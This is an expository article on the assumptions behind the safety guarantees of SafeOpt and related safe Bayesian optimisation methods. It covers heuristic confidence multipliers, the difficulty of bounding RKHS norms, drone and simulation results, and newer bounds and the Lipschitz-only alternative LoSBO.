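# Limits and criticisms of Andreas Krause's safe-exploration guarantees

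## What SafeOpt guarantees and what it assumes

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by experiment without ever running a harmful experiment. It arises when people have to tune a controller on a real machine or a treatment on a real patient. An engineer adjusting a flying robot's controller wants the best settings, but bad ones can crash the robot. A clinician choosing stimulation patterns for electrodes implanted along an injured spinal cord wants the pattern that best activates the leg muscles, but some patterns are painful. Both have to avoid harmful options without knowing in advance which ones they are.

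SafeOpt is the best-known algorithm for this problem with a proof. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015) and proved that, with high probability, it tries no unsafe setting and still finds a nearly optimal one among those it can safely reach. Andreas Krause, professor of computer science at ETH Zurich, is a coauthor, and his later work on safe exploration includes the reinforcement-learning algorithm proposed in *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024). SafeOpt's proof rests on assumptions about the unknown function, and critics including Christian Fiedler, Carsten Scherer and Sebastian Trimpe have questioned whether users can supply them.

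In the formal problem, a user has a finite set D of settings and an unknown function f that gives each setting x a true value f(x). A trial at x returns f(x) plus noise. Every setting the user tries must satisfy f(x) ≥ h, where h is the safety threshold. In the 2015 version, the same function measures both quality and safety, so a stimulation pattern is good if the muscles respond strongly and unacceptable if the response falls below h.

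### Predicting an unknown function

SafeOpt models f with a Gaussian process (GP), a probability model over functions that gives a predicted value (the posterior mean μ) and an uncertainty (the posterior standard deviation σ) at every setting. The user supplies a kernel k(x, x′), which determines how strongly the values at two settings are correlated. For most common kernels, the correlation falls with distance at a rate set by a parameter called the length scale. In the Matérn kernel that Krause and his coauthors later used on a drone, the correlation is 0.48 between settings one length scale apart and 0.03 between settings three length scales apart.

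After some trials the prediction at any x follows from two formulas:

μ(x) = **k**(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ **y**

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − **k**(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ **k**(x)

Here **y** lists the measurements, **k**(x) lists the kernel values between x and each setting tried so far, K is the table of kernel values among the tried settings, and I is the identity matrix. The user enters λ, the nominal noise variance. For example, with k(x, x) = 1, λ = 0.01 and a single measurement of 1, the formulas give μ = 0.89 and σ = 0.45 at a setting whose kernel value with the tried one is 0.9. Where the kernel value is only 0.1, they give μ = 0.10 and σ = 0.995, so the user has learned almost nothing about that setting from the measurement.

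The second formula does not contain the measurements **y**, so with the kernel fixed, σ depends on where the user has sampled and not on the values measured there. At the same sample points, σ is just as small for a function much rougher than the kernel allows for as it is for a smooth one.

Each kernel also has its own set of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). These functions are weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different points, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ). The square of the RKHS norm ‖f‖ is Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). Berkenkamp (2019), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, his doctoral thesis under Krause, describes the norm as a measure of how complex a function is with respect to the kernel. A function has a large norm if its value changes sharply between two settings that are very similar under the kernel. SafeOpt needs an upper limit B on the norm.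 It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast f can change with distance, so |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′).

### The algorithm

GP-UCB, an older method that Krause also helped develop, tries the setting with the highest μ + βσ, whether or not it is safe. SafeOpt tries only settings that it has already certified as safe.

1. It computes a confidence interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) for each setting from the data so far. The multiplier β comes from the theory.
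2. It intersects this interval with all earlier intervals for the same setting. The lower end ℓ(x) can then only rise and the upper end u(x) only fall. At the outset the interval is [h, ∞) for settings known to be safe and the whole number line for the rest.
3. It updates the safe set. A setting x′ enters if some x already in the set has ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h: even if x is as bad as its interval permits, and f falls as steeply as L permits, x′ is still safe.
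4. It finds the potential expanders. These are safe settings x for which u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one x′ outside the safe set, so that a good result at x could enlarge the set.
5. It finds the potential maximisers, the safe settings whose upper end u is at least as high as the best lower end ℓ of any safe setting.
6. Among expanders and maximisers together, it tries the setting with the widest interval.

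A user who stops the search can take the safe setting with the highest lower confidence bound, written x̂. The expanders affect how good that setting is. Sui and colleagues also ran a simpler rule, which tries the safe setting with the highest upper confidence bound. It sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it passed over poor settings on the boundary that would have enlarged the safe set.

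The intersection in step 2 helps the proof by keeping the safe set from shrinking, but it also means that if an interval ever excludes the true value, every later one will too.

### The theorem

No safe method can guarantee finding the global optimum, because unsafe settings may separate the best settings from those known to be safe. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best value that can be reached safely. Their definition starts from the seed set, the settings known to be safe at the beginning, and supposes that f can be learned up to an error η on every setting reached so far. A setting x is added if some reached x′ has f(x′) − η − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, and this step repeats until no more settings can be added. The resulting set is R(η), and the highest value of f within it is f*(η).

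Theorem 1 has these premises. The function f has Lipschitz constant L and norm at most B. The noise has mean zero given everything that came before, and its size never exceeds a fixed bound. The seed set is not empty, and all its members satisfy f(x) ≥ h. The multiplier satisfies β² = 2B² + 300γ log³(t/δ), where δ is the failure probability that the user chooses and γ is the information gain, a measure of how much t samples can reveal about the function. (Sui and colleagues let B bound the squared norm and write β for the squared multiplier; the formula here is theirs, rewritten.) Let t* be the smallest positive integer for which

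t* / (β²γ) ≥ C·(|R(0)| + 1) / η², with C = 8 / log(1 + 1/λ),

taking β and γ at t*. Then, for any η > 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, both of the following hold jointly with probability at least 1 − δ:

- every trial is safe, f(x_t) ≥ h for all t ≥ 1;
- from trial t* onwards the recommended setting is nearly the best reachable one, f(x̂) ≥ f*(η) − η.

This is a strong statement because the two claims hold jointly. The failure probability applies to both claims over the whole run, however long, rather than to each trial separately. The chance comes from the noise alone, since f is fixed. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), who extended SafeOpt to several constraints in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, point out that an adversary could even choose the function, as long as its norm stays within the bound.

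### Where each assumption enters

The safety half of the proof is short, and Berkenkamp and colleagues write it out in full. It is an induction. The seed settings are safe by assumption. Suppose the whole safe set was safe up to the last round, and a new setting x enters because of some z already in it. Then

h ≤ ℓ(z) − L·d(z, x) ≤ f(z) − L·d(z, x) ≤ f(x).

The first step is the entry rule. The next holds because the confidence interval at z contains f(z), and the last follows from the definition of a Lipschitz constant.

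The proof of near-optimality counts how many times the safe set can grow. While the safe set is unchanged, trials narrow the confidence intervals of the expanders and maximisers at a rate limited by the information gain, and after finitely many trials all of these intervals are narrower than η. Then either the safe set grows or there are no reachable points left to add. The safe set can grow at most as many times as R(0) has members.

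| Assumption | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| Seed set: not empty, every member truly safe | First step of the induction |
| Finite set of settings | Near-optimality only: the safe set can grow only finitely often |
| Kernel | Every μ, σ and γ; it also defines the norm that B limits |
| Norm bound B | Size of β, and so the claim that the intervals contain f |
| Lipschitz constant L | Step from a certified setting to an untried neighbour; definition of the reachable set |
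| Noise: mean zero given the past, bounded size | The claim that the intervals contain f |

The kernel, B and the noise model are all used to show that the confidence intervals contain f at every point and in every round. If the intervals do not, the middle step of the argument fails and the theorem does not guarantee safety.

Sui and colleagues remark in a footnote that the norm assumption holds automatically if D is finite and the kernel is universal, which means, roughly, flexible enough to approximate any continuous function. This is correct, but the norm can still be very large. On finitely many settings, such a kernel can reproduce any list of values **v** exactly, and the squared norm is then **v**ᵀK⁻¹**v**, with K now the kernel table for all of D. For example, suppose two settings have true values 1 and −1, and k(x, x) = 1. If the kernel value between them is 0.5, the norm is 2.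 At 0.99 it is about 14, and at 0.9999 about 141. The formula for β also requires a specific number B, and computing the norm requires **v**, the function the user is trying to learn.

The effect of a wrong L is easier to see. Suppose h = 0 and SafeOpt has certified a lower bound of 0.6 at some setting. With L = 2, it certifies every setting within a distance of 0.3, because 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 = 0. If f can really change at a rate of 4, the value at that distance could be 0.6 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.6, well below the threshold, and only settings within 0.15 were safe to certify. An L that is too large makes SafeOpt too cautious. With L = 8, the radius shrinks to 0.075, and the search may stall next to the seed. SafeOpt does not correct L as data come in.

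L need not be a separate guess. If one measures distance with the kernel, as √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)), then ‖f‖ is a valid Lipschitz constant. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause therefore set L equal to their norm bound in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*. This removes an assumption, but the intervals and the step to neighbouring settings then both depend on B, and both can be wrong if B is too small.

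### The case for a conditional guarantee

Sui and colleagues defend the theorem's conditions as unavoidable, writing that without any assumptions about f, the problem is "clearly a hopeless task". Turchetta and colleagues explain that the first trial may be harmful if there is no seed set. They add that without some regularity, a result at one setting gives no information about any other, so the only way to learn whether a setting is safe is to try it.

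Berkenkamp argues that requiring a safe seed does not assume the problem away, because the seed only has to be safe. A car learning to lap a track quickly can start by standing still or creeping along the middle of the lane, and it still has nearly everything to learn about the fast line. He does criticize some rival approaches for assuming the problem away, such as those that require a human supervisor or a known backup strategy in every state.

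Berkenkamp prefers to assume conditions on the function f that imply valid confidence intervals, rather than assume directly that the model's intervals are valid. He allows that the direct assumption may be the only option for neural networks. An argument for stating conditions on f is that engineers can compare them with what they know about the machine, and critics can challenge them.

Krause mentions the conditions when he presents the work. In the abstract of his talk *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krause, 2018), he promises methods that are safe and converge to a reachable optimum "under some regularity conditions". In his slides for *Safe and Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Krause, 2021), he states the theorem informally, starting with "suitable conditions" on the kernel and the functions. Neither phrase indicates how hard the conditions are to check. The impossibility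 argument shows that some assumption is unavoidable, but it doesn't settle whether a user can verify these particular ones, and even a precisely stated bound can be a guess.

The first experiments did little to test SafeOpt's assumptions. Sui and colleagues drew 100 random functions from a GP on a 50-by-50 grid, ran the algorithm from 100 safe starting points on each, and estimated L from functions drawn from the same GP. They say these synthetic experiments were meant to check the theory where its assumptions hold, and unsafe samples were very unlikely in that setting. They also used recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries, fitting the kernel to data from 351 stimulations covering 126 electrode configurations. SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable configurations, while GP-UCB soon violated the safety threshold. But a clinician treating a new patient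 would not have such recordings from that patient to fit the kernel.

### Several constraints, and a drone

In robotics, performance and safety are often different quantities. An aggressive controller may track its target closely and still shake the vehicle apart. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore built SafeOpt-MC, which optimises f subject to any number of separate, unknown constraints gᵢ(x) ≥ 0, each measured with noise. A setting enters the safe set only if it is certified safe under every constraint. The algorithm next tries the expander or maximiser with the widest confidence interval for any of the functions. Berkenkamp and colleagues treat performance and constraints as one function with an extra input that selects the quantity, so they can reuse the 2015 proof almost unchanged. They also loosen the noise condition, requiring only that large errors be about as rare as under a Gaussian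 distribution.

For practical use, Berkenkamp and colleagues drop the Lipschitz constant L. They acknowledge that a wrong constant can make the search too cautious or lead it to unsafe settings, and they find the kernel more intuitive to specify. Their practical variant certifies a setting when the lower end of its GP interval is above the threshold for every constraint, and it no longer intersects intervals across rounds. (Sui and colleagues had already suggested certifying by intervals alone, as the case L = ∞.) Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that this variant remains safe with probability at least 1 − δ, given valid intervals, but they do not prove that it explores everything reachable. The user still needs to know how rough the function is, and must now express that knowledge entirely through the kernel and β.

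Krause and his coauthors tested the practical variant of SafeOpt on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small commercial quadrotor, with an overhead camera system to track its position. They fixed β at 2 instead of the value for which the guarantee was proven. They set the length scales and variances by hand before each experiment and kept them fixed, because refitting them during the search would invalidate the confidence intervals.

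The first task was to tune two gains of a linear controller for a one-metre change of position. The only constraint was that no trial could perform much worse than the initial controller. The search range deliberately included gains that were certain to cause a crash. In 30 trials, the algorithm mapped the performance function and found a much faster and smoother response, without trying any gains that performed below the threshold.

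The second task used a nonlinear controller, with tracking error as the measure of performance. When Berkenkamp and colleagues again constrained performance alone, the algorithm tried increasingly aggressive settings until the drone crashed. They ended that run and blamed the choice of constraint, because high gains amplify measurement noise and tracking error does not capture that danger. After they added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on angular velocity, the algorithm stopped short of the dangerous region and improved performance by raising the damping instead. The theorem covers only the quantities that the user has specified as constraints. The confidence interval for performance may also have been wrong, since a crash would presumably ruin the tracking error too, but they do not report the tracking error for that trial.

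Under both kinds of constraint, the drone next learned to fly a circle of one-metre radius at one metre per second, with an average tracking error of at most 0.2 metres, and violated neither constraint. Berkenkamp and colleagues then added speed as an input to the kernel, which let them reuse what the drone had learned at low speed and safely raise the speed to 1.8 metres per second.

These flights show that the method works on real hardware when used by people who know the vehicle, and who chose settings that turned out to be conservative for the nonlinear controller. They are weak evidence about the failure rate, because the authors report only one optimisation run per task. Four of those runs were clean once the constraints were right, but if one run in five failed, four clean runs in a row would still happen about 41% of the time.

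## Proven confidence bounds and the ones used in practice

The drone flew with β = 2, but the β in SafeOpt's theorem grows with the number of trials and is usually far larger. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) make this mismatch their first criticism in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. To the best of their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants has replaced the proven β with a heuristic. They include the original 2015 experiments, because Sui and colleagues do not report the exact settings but their description suggests a heuristic. If Fiedler and colleagues are right, the guarantee did not cover any of these implementations.

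### What a Bayesian interval promises

A GP is a Bayesian model, so its intervals depend on a prior distribution over functions. If the true function f were drawn at random from that prior, and the noise were Gaussian with variance λ, then μ(x) ± 2σ(x) would contain f(x) with probability about 95%.

That figure applies to one setting in one round. SafeOpt's safety proof requires the intervals to hold at every setting in every round. If the errors at 20 settings were independent, all 20 intervals would hold at once only 39% of the time. Errors at neighbouring settings are correlated, so the real figure is higher, but still below 95%.

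The 95% is also an average over functions, so the intervals could hold almost always for most functions and almost never for a few. An engineer has one machine, with one fixed function, and wants to know how often the noise will produce a wrong interval for that function. Statisticians call a bound on that error rate frequentist.

In *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) explain why control engineers need frequentist bounds. A common method is to learn a set of possible models from data and then design a controller that works for every model in the set. The method is only as reliable as the claim that the true system is in the set. The set must also be small, because a controller that must work for too many models performs badly or may not exist.

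Krause's group does not dispute any of this, and the disagreement is about which β to use. In his thesis, Berkenkamp also distinguishes a Bayesian belief from a function that is "unknown but fixed a priori".

### The formulas for β

SafeOpt's β, √(2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ)), comes from an earlier paper by Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2010). The information in a particular set of samples is ½ ln det(I + K/λ), where det is the determinant and K is the kernel table for the settings tried. γ is the largest value that any choice of the same number of samples could reach. For standard kernels, the published bounds on γ are mostly asymptotic, so they do not give a user a number to put into a program. However, Berkenkamp and colleagues note that one can approximate γ numerically to within a small constant factor.

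Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) improved the formula a great deal:

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Here R, the noise level, is the standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution in which large errors are about as rare as in the real noise. The result requires λ to be at least 1, which a user can arrange by rescaling the measurements. The bound no longer includes the factor of 300 or the cubed logarithm, but it still depends on γ.

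Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe removed γ. They observed that a user needs the interval only after the data are in, so there is no reason to allow for the worst data set that might have occurred. Their Theorem 1 assumes that f has norm at most B, that the noise has level R given everything that came before, and that each setting is chosen using past data only. With probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals then hold at all settings and after any number of samples with

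β = B + R√(ln det(K + λ̄I) + 2 ln(1/δ)), where λ̄ = max{1, λ}

The proof is nearly the same as Chowdhury and Gopalan's, but stops before the step that replaces the determinant with γ. Nobody can compute this β before the experiment, so it can't be used to predict how many trials a search will take, but it does determine which settings are safe at the current step.

This 2021 version of the formula gives bounds that are too narrow when λ is below 1. For example, with a single Gaussian measurement, R = B = 1, δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, σ is 0.01 at the measured setting. The formula then gives a half-width of 0.04 around a reading whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. Fiedler and colleagues' 2024 restatement of the theorem corrects this by replacing R with R/√λ and K with (λ̄/λ)K. The two versions agree at λ = 1.

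An older result turns out to be at least as good. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that one can deduce the following from Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis (2013):

β = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(√det(I + K/λ) / δ))

For λ up to 1 this equals the restated 2021 theorem, and for larger λ it is slightly smaller. Their paper omits the square root on the determinant, but the next line of their algebra is true only with it. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, 2026) includes the root. Without it, the formula gives intervals that are wider than necessary but still valid.

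Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe also give a bound without any determinant, for data whose settings do not depend on the noise. In their Proposition 2 the half-width is Bσ(x) plus a separate noise term,

R ‖(K + λI)⁻¹**k**(x)‖ √(N + 2√(N ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ)),

where N is the number of samples. This suits an engineer who collects one batch of data and then designs a controller. It does not suit SafeOpt, which picks each setting in the light of earlier noisy results and needs intervals that hold in every round.

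### How far apart the formulas are

Suppose B = 10, t = 10, δ = 0.01, γ = 5 and R = √λ, and the samples carry the full 5 units of information, so ln det(I + K/λ) = 10. A candidate setting has μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.05, and the safety threshold is h = 0.

| Source of β | β | Lower bound μ − βσ | Certified safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt's formula | 703 | −34.7 | No |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan, after rescaling to λ = 1 | 14.6 | −0.23 | No |
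| Determinant of the actual data | 14.4 | −0.22 | No |
| Common practice | 2 | 0.40 | Yes |

Most of the improvement came in 2017. The determinant adds little here because the samples in this example are as informative as they can be. If they carried only 2 units of information, β would be 13.6. The determinant's larger practical benefit is that a program can compute it exactly.

B alone accounts for 10 of the 14.4, so a better treatment of the noise cannot bring β below 10 as long as the half-width has the form βσ. With R = √λ and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 3.03 even for a function that is zero everywhere and before any data, so 2 is not a rounded version of the proven value. If the measurements are much less noisy than λ suggests, the formula gives roughly B, and a user who sets β = 2 is in effect assuming that the norm is below 2.

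A larger β requires many more trials. When an engineer repeats a measurement at one setting, σ shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of repeats. Matching the interval width of β = 2 therefore takes about 50 times as many repeats with β = 14.4. With β = 703 it takes more than 120,000 times as many, even ignoring the growth of β as measurements accumulate.

### Why researchers chose a constant

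Fiedler and colleagues list the constants they found. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used 2 in their 2016 drone paper, as did Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause in a paper on safe exploration the same year. Helwa and colleagues (2019) and Baumann and colleagues (2021) used 3, and Sukhija and colleagues (2022) used 4.

Berkenkamp, Krause and their colleagues say they use a constant β because the proven one may be "impractically conservative for experiments". They list this among changes that give up some of the theoretical guarantees. They write that a constant "roughly corresponds to bounding the failure probability per iteration", rather than over the whole run. Berkenkamp adds in his thesis that this holds in the Bayesian setting, where the function is drawn from the GP. He again fixed β at 2 in two later sets of simulations with an inverted pendulum. In the first, he did so to learn from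 less data, and he describes the resulting safety condition as holding for each state separately, not for all states jointly.

A confidence bound that holds at each iteration is much weaker than one that holds for the whole run. Under the Bayesian assumptions, a setting whose lower bound is exactly at the threshold has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe when β = 2. If each of 30 trials independently had that risk, about half of all runs would include at least one unsafe trial. The true figure should be lower because many trials are well inside the boundary, but SafeOpt samples near the boundary by design.

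The difficulty of computing γ does not fully explain the choice. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the safety result still holds with the information actually gained in place of γ. Berkenkamp's 2019 thesis gives such a bound, β = B + 4R√(I + 1 + ln(1/δ)), where I is the information in the data. In the example above, β is about 23. So the group could compute β from data, given B, two years before the 2021 paper. Either the intervals were still too wide to be useful, or nobody had a value for B.

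Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe object that nobody has shown how to derive a constant β from the properties of a real machine. The failure probability, noise level and norm bound in the proven formulas each have a clear meaning. They also point out that a constant does not account for the information gain growing with the number of samples. These are good objections to calling the result a guarantee, though a parameter's clear meaning helps little if the user cannot find its value.

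Fiedler and colleagues accept that a constant β can be a useful heuristic, and they cite the successful robot experiments as evidence. But they object that SafeOpt is meant for problems in which no unsafe trial is acceptable. In such a problem, an engineer cannot tune β by trial and error, because the errors would be unsafe trials.

### What happens with β = 2

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the intervals without SafeOpt. They generated 100 random functions of norm 10, using a squared exponential kernel (a common kernel for very smooth functions) with a length scale of about 0.14. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets, each with 100 random inputs between 0 and 1 and Gaussian noise of variance 0.01. The GP used the same kernel as the functions. They checked whether μ ± 2σ contained the whole function on a fine grid from −2 to 2. The interval failed to do so for an average of 2727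 of the 10,000 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3882 across functions.

That standard deviation is close to the largest possible for such an average, about 4450, which suggests that the intervals failed nearly always for some functions and hardly ever for others. An average over functions can hide this pattern. The design also contributes, because three quarters of the grid lies outside the region with data. Far from the data, the interval is the prior one, about −2 to 2 if k(x, x) = 1, and a function that goes beyond those limits there falls outside the interval regardless of the noise. SafeOpt rarely has to rely on predictions so far from its data, so the 27% is a poor guide to how often a run would be unsafe.

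To answer that question more directly, they ran SafeOpt itself in a second experiment on 100 functions of norm 10, with 10,000 runs per function and 20 trials per run. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's mean value, so that much of the range was unsafe, and supplied a Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope they found. With β = 2, 3.95% of runs included an unsafe trial, rising to 28.62% for the worst function.

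The worst function appears to be the one used in the opening demonstration, where 2862 of 10,000 runs were unsafe. A reader who takes that demonstration as typical will overestimate the average risk about sevenfold. The worst case still matters to a user who cares about one particular machine, because the method provides no way to tell which kind of function that machine has.

As a remedy, Fiedler and colleagues propose Real-β-SafeOpt, the original algorithm with β computed from the determinant formula after every trial. With δ = 0.01 and the true norm of 10, none of its runs was unsafe.

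| | β = 2 | Proven β, true norm |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs, average over functions | 3.95% | 0% |
| Unsafe runs, worst function | 28.62% | 0% |
| Runs that never got started | 1.93% | 30.40% |
| Final performance | 88.75% | 82.45% |

Final performance here is the recommended setting's height above the threshold, as a percentage of the best overall setting's height. The loss of about six points is modest, but nearly a third of the runs never got started, which is worse. The theorem allows up to 1% of runs to fail, and none did in about a million, so even the improved β was more conservative than these functions required.

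These rates are hard to apply to hardware. The test functions are synthetic, and a norm of 10 makes the test demanding because, with k(x, x) = 1, such a function can reach values of 10, while the GP prior puts values mostly between −2 and 2. The norm of the drone's performance function is unknown. Fiedler and colleagues also tested the original algorithm, which uses a Lipschitz constant and intersects its confidence intervals, while the drone used a variant that does neither.

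The four drone runs without a failure are consistent with the simulations, because even at the worst function's failure rate of 28.62%, four such runs in a row would happen 26% of the time. The simulations show that β = 2 can fail often even when the kernel and the Lipschitz constant are both correct, but how often it fails on real machines is still unknown.

### Tighter bounds since 2024

If engineers use β = 2 because the proven intervals are too wide, narrower proven intervals would remove that reason. In *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression*, Flynn (2024) obtains the interval by solving an optimisation problem instead of evaluating a formula. The direct form of the problem soon becomes impractical because it gains variables with every sample, but an equivalent form can be solved efficiently. Flynn proves that the new bounds are always tighter than the existing ones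 for the same setting, and finds that GP-UCB performs better with them while using a comparable amount of computation.

Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, drop the probability model for the noise. They assume a limit Γ² on the sum of the squared errors, and ask how high or low f could be at a given point without contradicting the data. For any positive λ the answer lies within μ ± βσ, with

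β² = B² + Γ²/λ − **y**ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹**y**

and choosing the best λ separately for each point and each side gives the tightest interval that these assumptions allow. Unlike the earlier formulas, this β depends on the measured values. The last term subtracts the complexity that the data have already used up. If β² comes out negative, the data contradict the user's assumptions about B or the noise.

A comparison of this interval with the probabilistic, determinant-based one used functions of norm 1, bounded noise and up to 1000 samples. The new interval was much narrower with few samples, which is how SafeOpt usually works. With many samples it stopped improving, while the probabilistic interval kept shrinking because it assumes independent errors, which average out. The new interval also holds when noise is biased or correlated, which would make the probabilistic one misleading.

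Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, weaken the grip of B on the result. Like Proposition 2, their half-width has separate terms for the norm and the noise, but it holds at all settings and all times, and B multiplies a smaller quantity than σ:

σ̃(x) = √(σ²(x) − λ‖(K + λI)⁻¹**k**(x)‖²)

For a single measurement with k(x, x) = 1 and λ = 0.01, σ at the measured setting is 0.0995 and σ̃ is 0.0099. With B = 10, using σ̃ instead of σ reduces the norm's contribution to the half-width from about 1 to about 0.1, before the noise term is added. The improvement is greatest close to settings already tried, because σ̃ is nearly as large as σ far from the data. Noise terms have been derived for several kinds of noise, including noise for which the user knows only a limit on the variance.

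*Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026) extends such bounds to functions with several outputs. It scores each method from 0 (the tightest possible interval) to 1 (an interval that ignores the data). In other recent work, Jagdt and colleagues approximate the GP with a finite set of sine and cosine waves to keep computation manageable on large data sets, and add the approximation error to the interval. In a safe-control task, their method explored about as well as a full GP.

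These advances make it harder to justify β = 2 by the width of the proven bounds alone, but the user must still supply the norm bound B. Lahr and colleagues list the need to know a correct norm bound as a limitation of their method and note that people usually estimate it from data. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on a numerical bound on the norm.

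## Whether a user can know the norm bound, and what could replace it

Every proven formula for β above contains B, or a quantity computed from it, so a user has to enter a number for B before the first trial. Fiedler and colleagues accept that f usually has a finite norm if the kernel suits the problem. Their second criticism is that, to the best of their knowledge, no method turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound on that norm, except in trivial cases.

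They suggest that the problem attracted little attention because most kernel methods never use the norm bound. For example, the theory of support vector machines needs the target function to belong to a suitable space, but the algorithm runs without knowing the function's norm, whereas SafeOpt needs a bound on it at every step.

### Why the norm is hard to bound

Fiedler and colleagues look among the mathematical descriptions of the norm for one that an engineer could use. One of these descriptions uses samples. Suppose a user knows the exact values **v** of f at finitely many settings. The smallest-norm function through those values has norm √(**v**ᵀK⁻¹**v**), so the norm of f is at least that large. As the user adds settings, this figure rises towards the true norm without exceeding it. Finite data therefore give only a lower bound in general, as Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain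 in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*. A user can find out from data that a proposed B is too small, but cannot confirm that it is large enough, because a narrow spike between two tried settings would leave the samples unchanged and could make the norm arbitrarily large.

Mercer's theorem gives another description of the norm. If f is a sum of fixed basis functions with coefficients cⱼ, its squared norm is Σⱼ cⱼ²/λⱼ, where the numbers λⱼ shrink towards zero. To bound this sum, a user would need increasingly strict limits on infinitely many coefficients. Fiedler and colleagues know of no practically relevant case in which anyone has derived such limits from realistic prior knowledge.

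For many kernels, one can also understand the norm by splitting f into waves and adding up their energies, with more weight on higher frequencies. These weights can be extreme. Under the squared exponential kernel, a ripple with a wavelength of one length scale has about 10,000 times the norm of a ripple of the same height and extent with a wavelength of four length scales. A ripple a thousandth as high as the main trend can therefore account for nearly all of the norm, yet an engineer would probably never see it in noisy measurements.

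The norm bound also means little apart from the kernel. Wenzel and colleagues list the norm of the sine wave sin(2πx), for x between −1 and 1, under three Matérn kernels. It is 4.5 under the roughest kernel and 21.2 and 64.7 under the two smoother ones. Even an engineer who knew the curve perfectly would still have to calculate its norm for the chosen kernel.

B must also cover the whole search range, including the part that a safe algorithm never visits. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, expect the norm to be largest there. Their example is a system that multiplies its deviation from the target by a factor *a* at every step. With *a* = 0.9999 the deviation dies out, and with *a* = 1.0001 it grows exponentially. Performance changes sharply between these nearly identical settings, which makes the norm large.

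As with β, users cannot tune B by trial and error. They also cannot just choose a very cautious value, because without a reference point they cannot tell whether 10 or 10,000 would be cautious.

### What happens when B is wrong

Fiedler and colleagues repeated their SafeOpt experiment with the proven β, this time using values of B below and above the true norm of 10.

| | B = 2.5 | B = 10 (true norm) | B = 20 |
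|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs, average over functions | 0.859% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe runs, worst function | 13.38% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that never started exploring | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% |
| Final performance | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% |

The theorem guarantees at most δ = 1% for each function. For B = 2.5, the average is below this limit but the worst function exceeded it more than thirteenfold, so a user who looked only at averages would wrongly think that this value was fine. B = 20 is a valid upper bound, so the theorem holds, but in two thirds of the runs the algorithm never left its starting point.

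Setting B four times too low gives the best final performance in the table and usually causes no accident. A user who adjusted B until the search worked well would therefore tend to choose an unsafe value.

### Certifying settings without the norm

Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety should not depend on B at all. Their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), keeps SafeOpt's search but changes the rule for entering the safe set. The user supplies the Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the measurement error. After a reading y at a setting x, another setting x′ enters if

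y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The proof takes one line. The true value at x is at least y − E, and f can fall by at most L·d(x, x′) on the way to x′, so

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Suppose the reading is 0.6, with E = 0.1, L = 2 and h = 0. The true value is then at least 0.5, so LoSBO certifies as safe every setting within a distance of 0.5/2 = 0.25 of the measured one.

This guarantee holds with certainty, rather than with some probability, as long as L and E are correct and the seed set is safe. The GP is now used only to choose where to look next, so a user can choose β freely, change it during the run or enter a wrong length scale, and the worst result is a poor search. LoSBO removes the kernel and B from the safety argument without adding any assumptions, because the 2015 theorem already assumed a Lipschitz constant and bounded noise.

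In practice, Fiedler and colleagues suggest making E twice the noise limit. Otherwise a setting that is truly safe but close to the threshold can produce a reading below h, and an operator may trigger an emergency stop. If the 0.1 in the example was the exact noise limit, doubling E reduces the certified radius from 0.25 to 0.2.

With β = 2 and the doubled E, LoSBO had no unsafe runs on the same kind of test functions. Only 0.018% of runs failed to start, and final performance was 90.90%, better than SafeOpt achieved with the correct B. Fiedler and colleagues think the overoptimistic β = 2 helps because it speeds up the search and can no longer cause an unsafe trial. The absence of unsafe runs is not very informative by itself, because they took L from the true function and knew the noise limit exactly. The experiment is more useful for showing that a search under this rule need not be slow,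 at least when the noise never exceeds 0.01.

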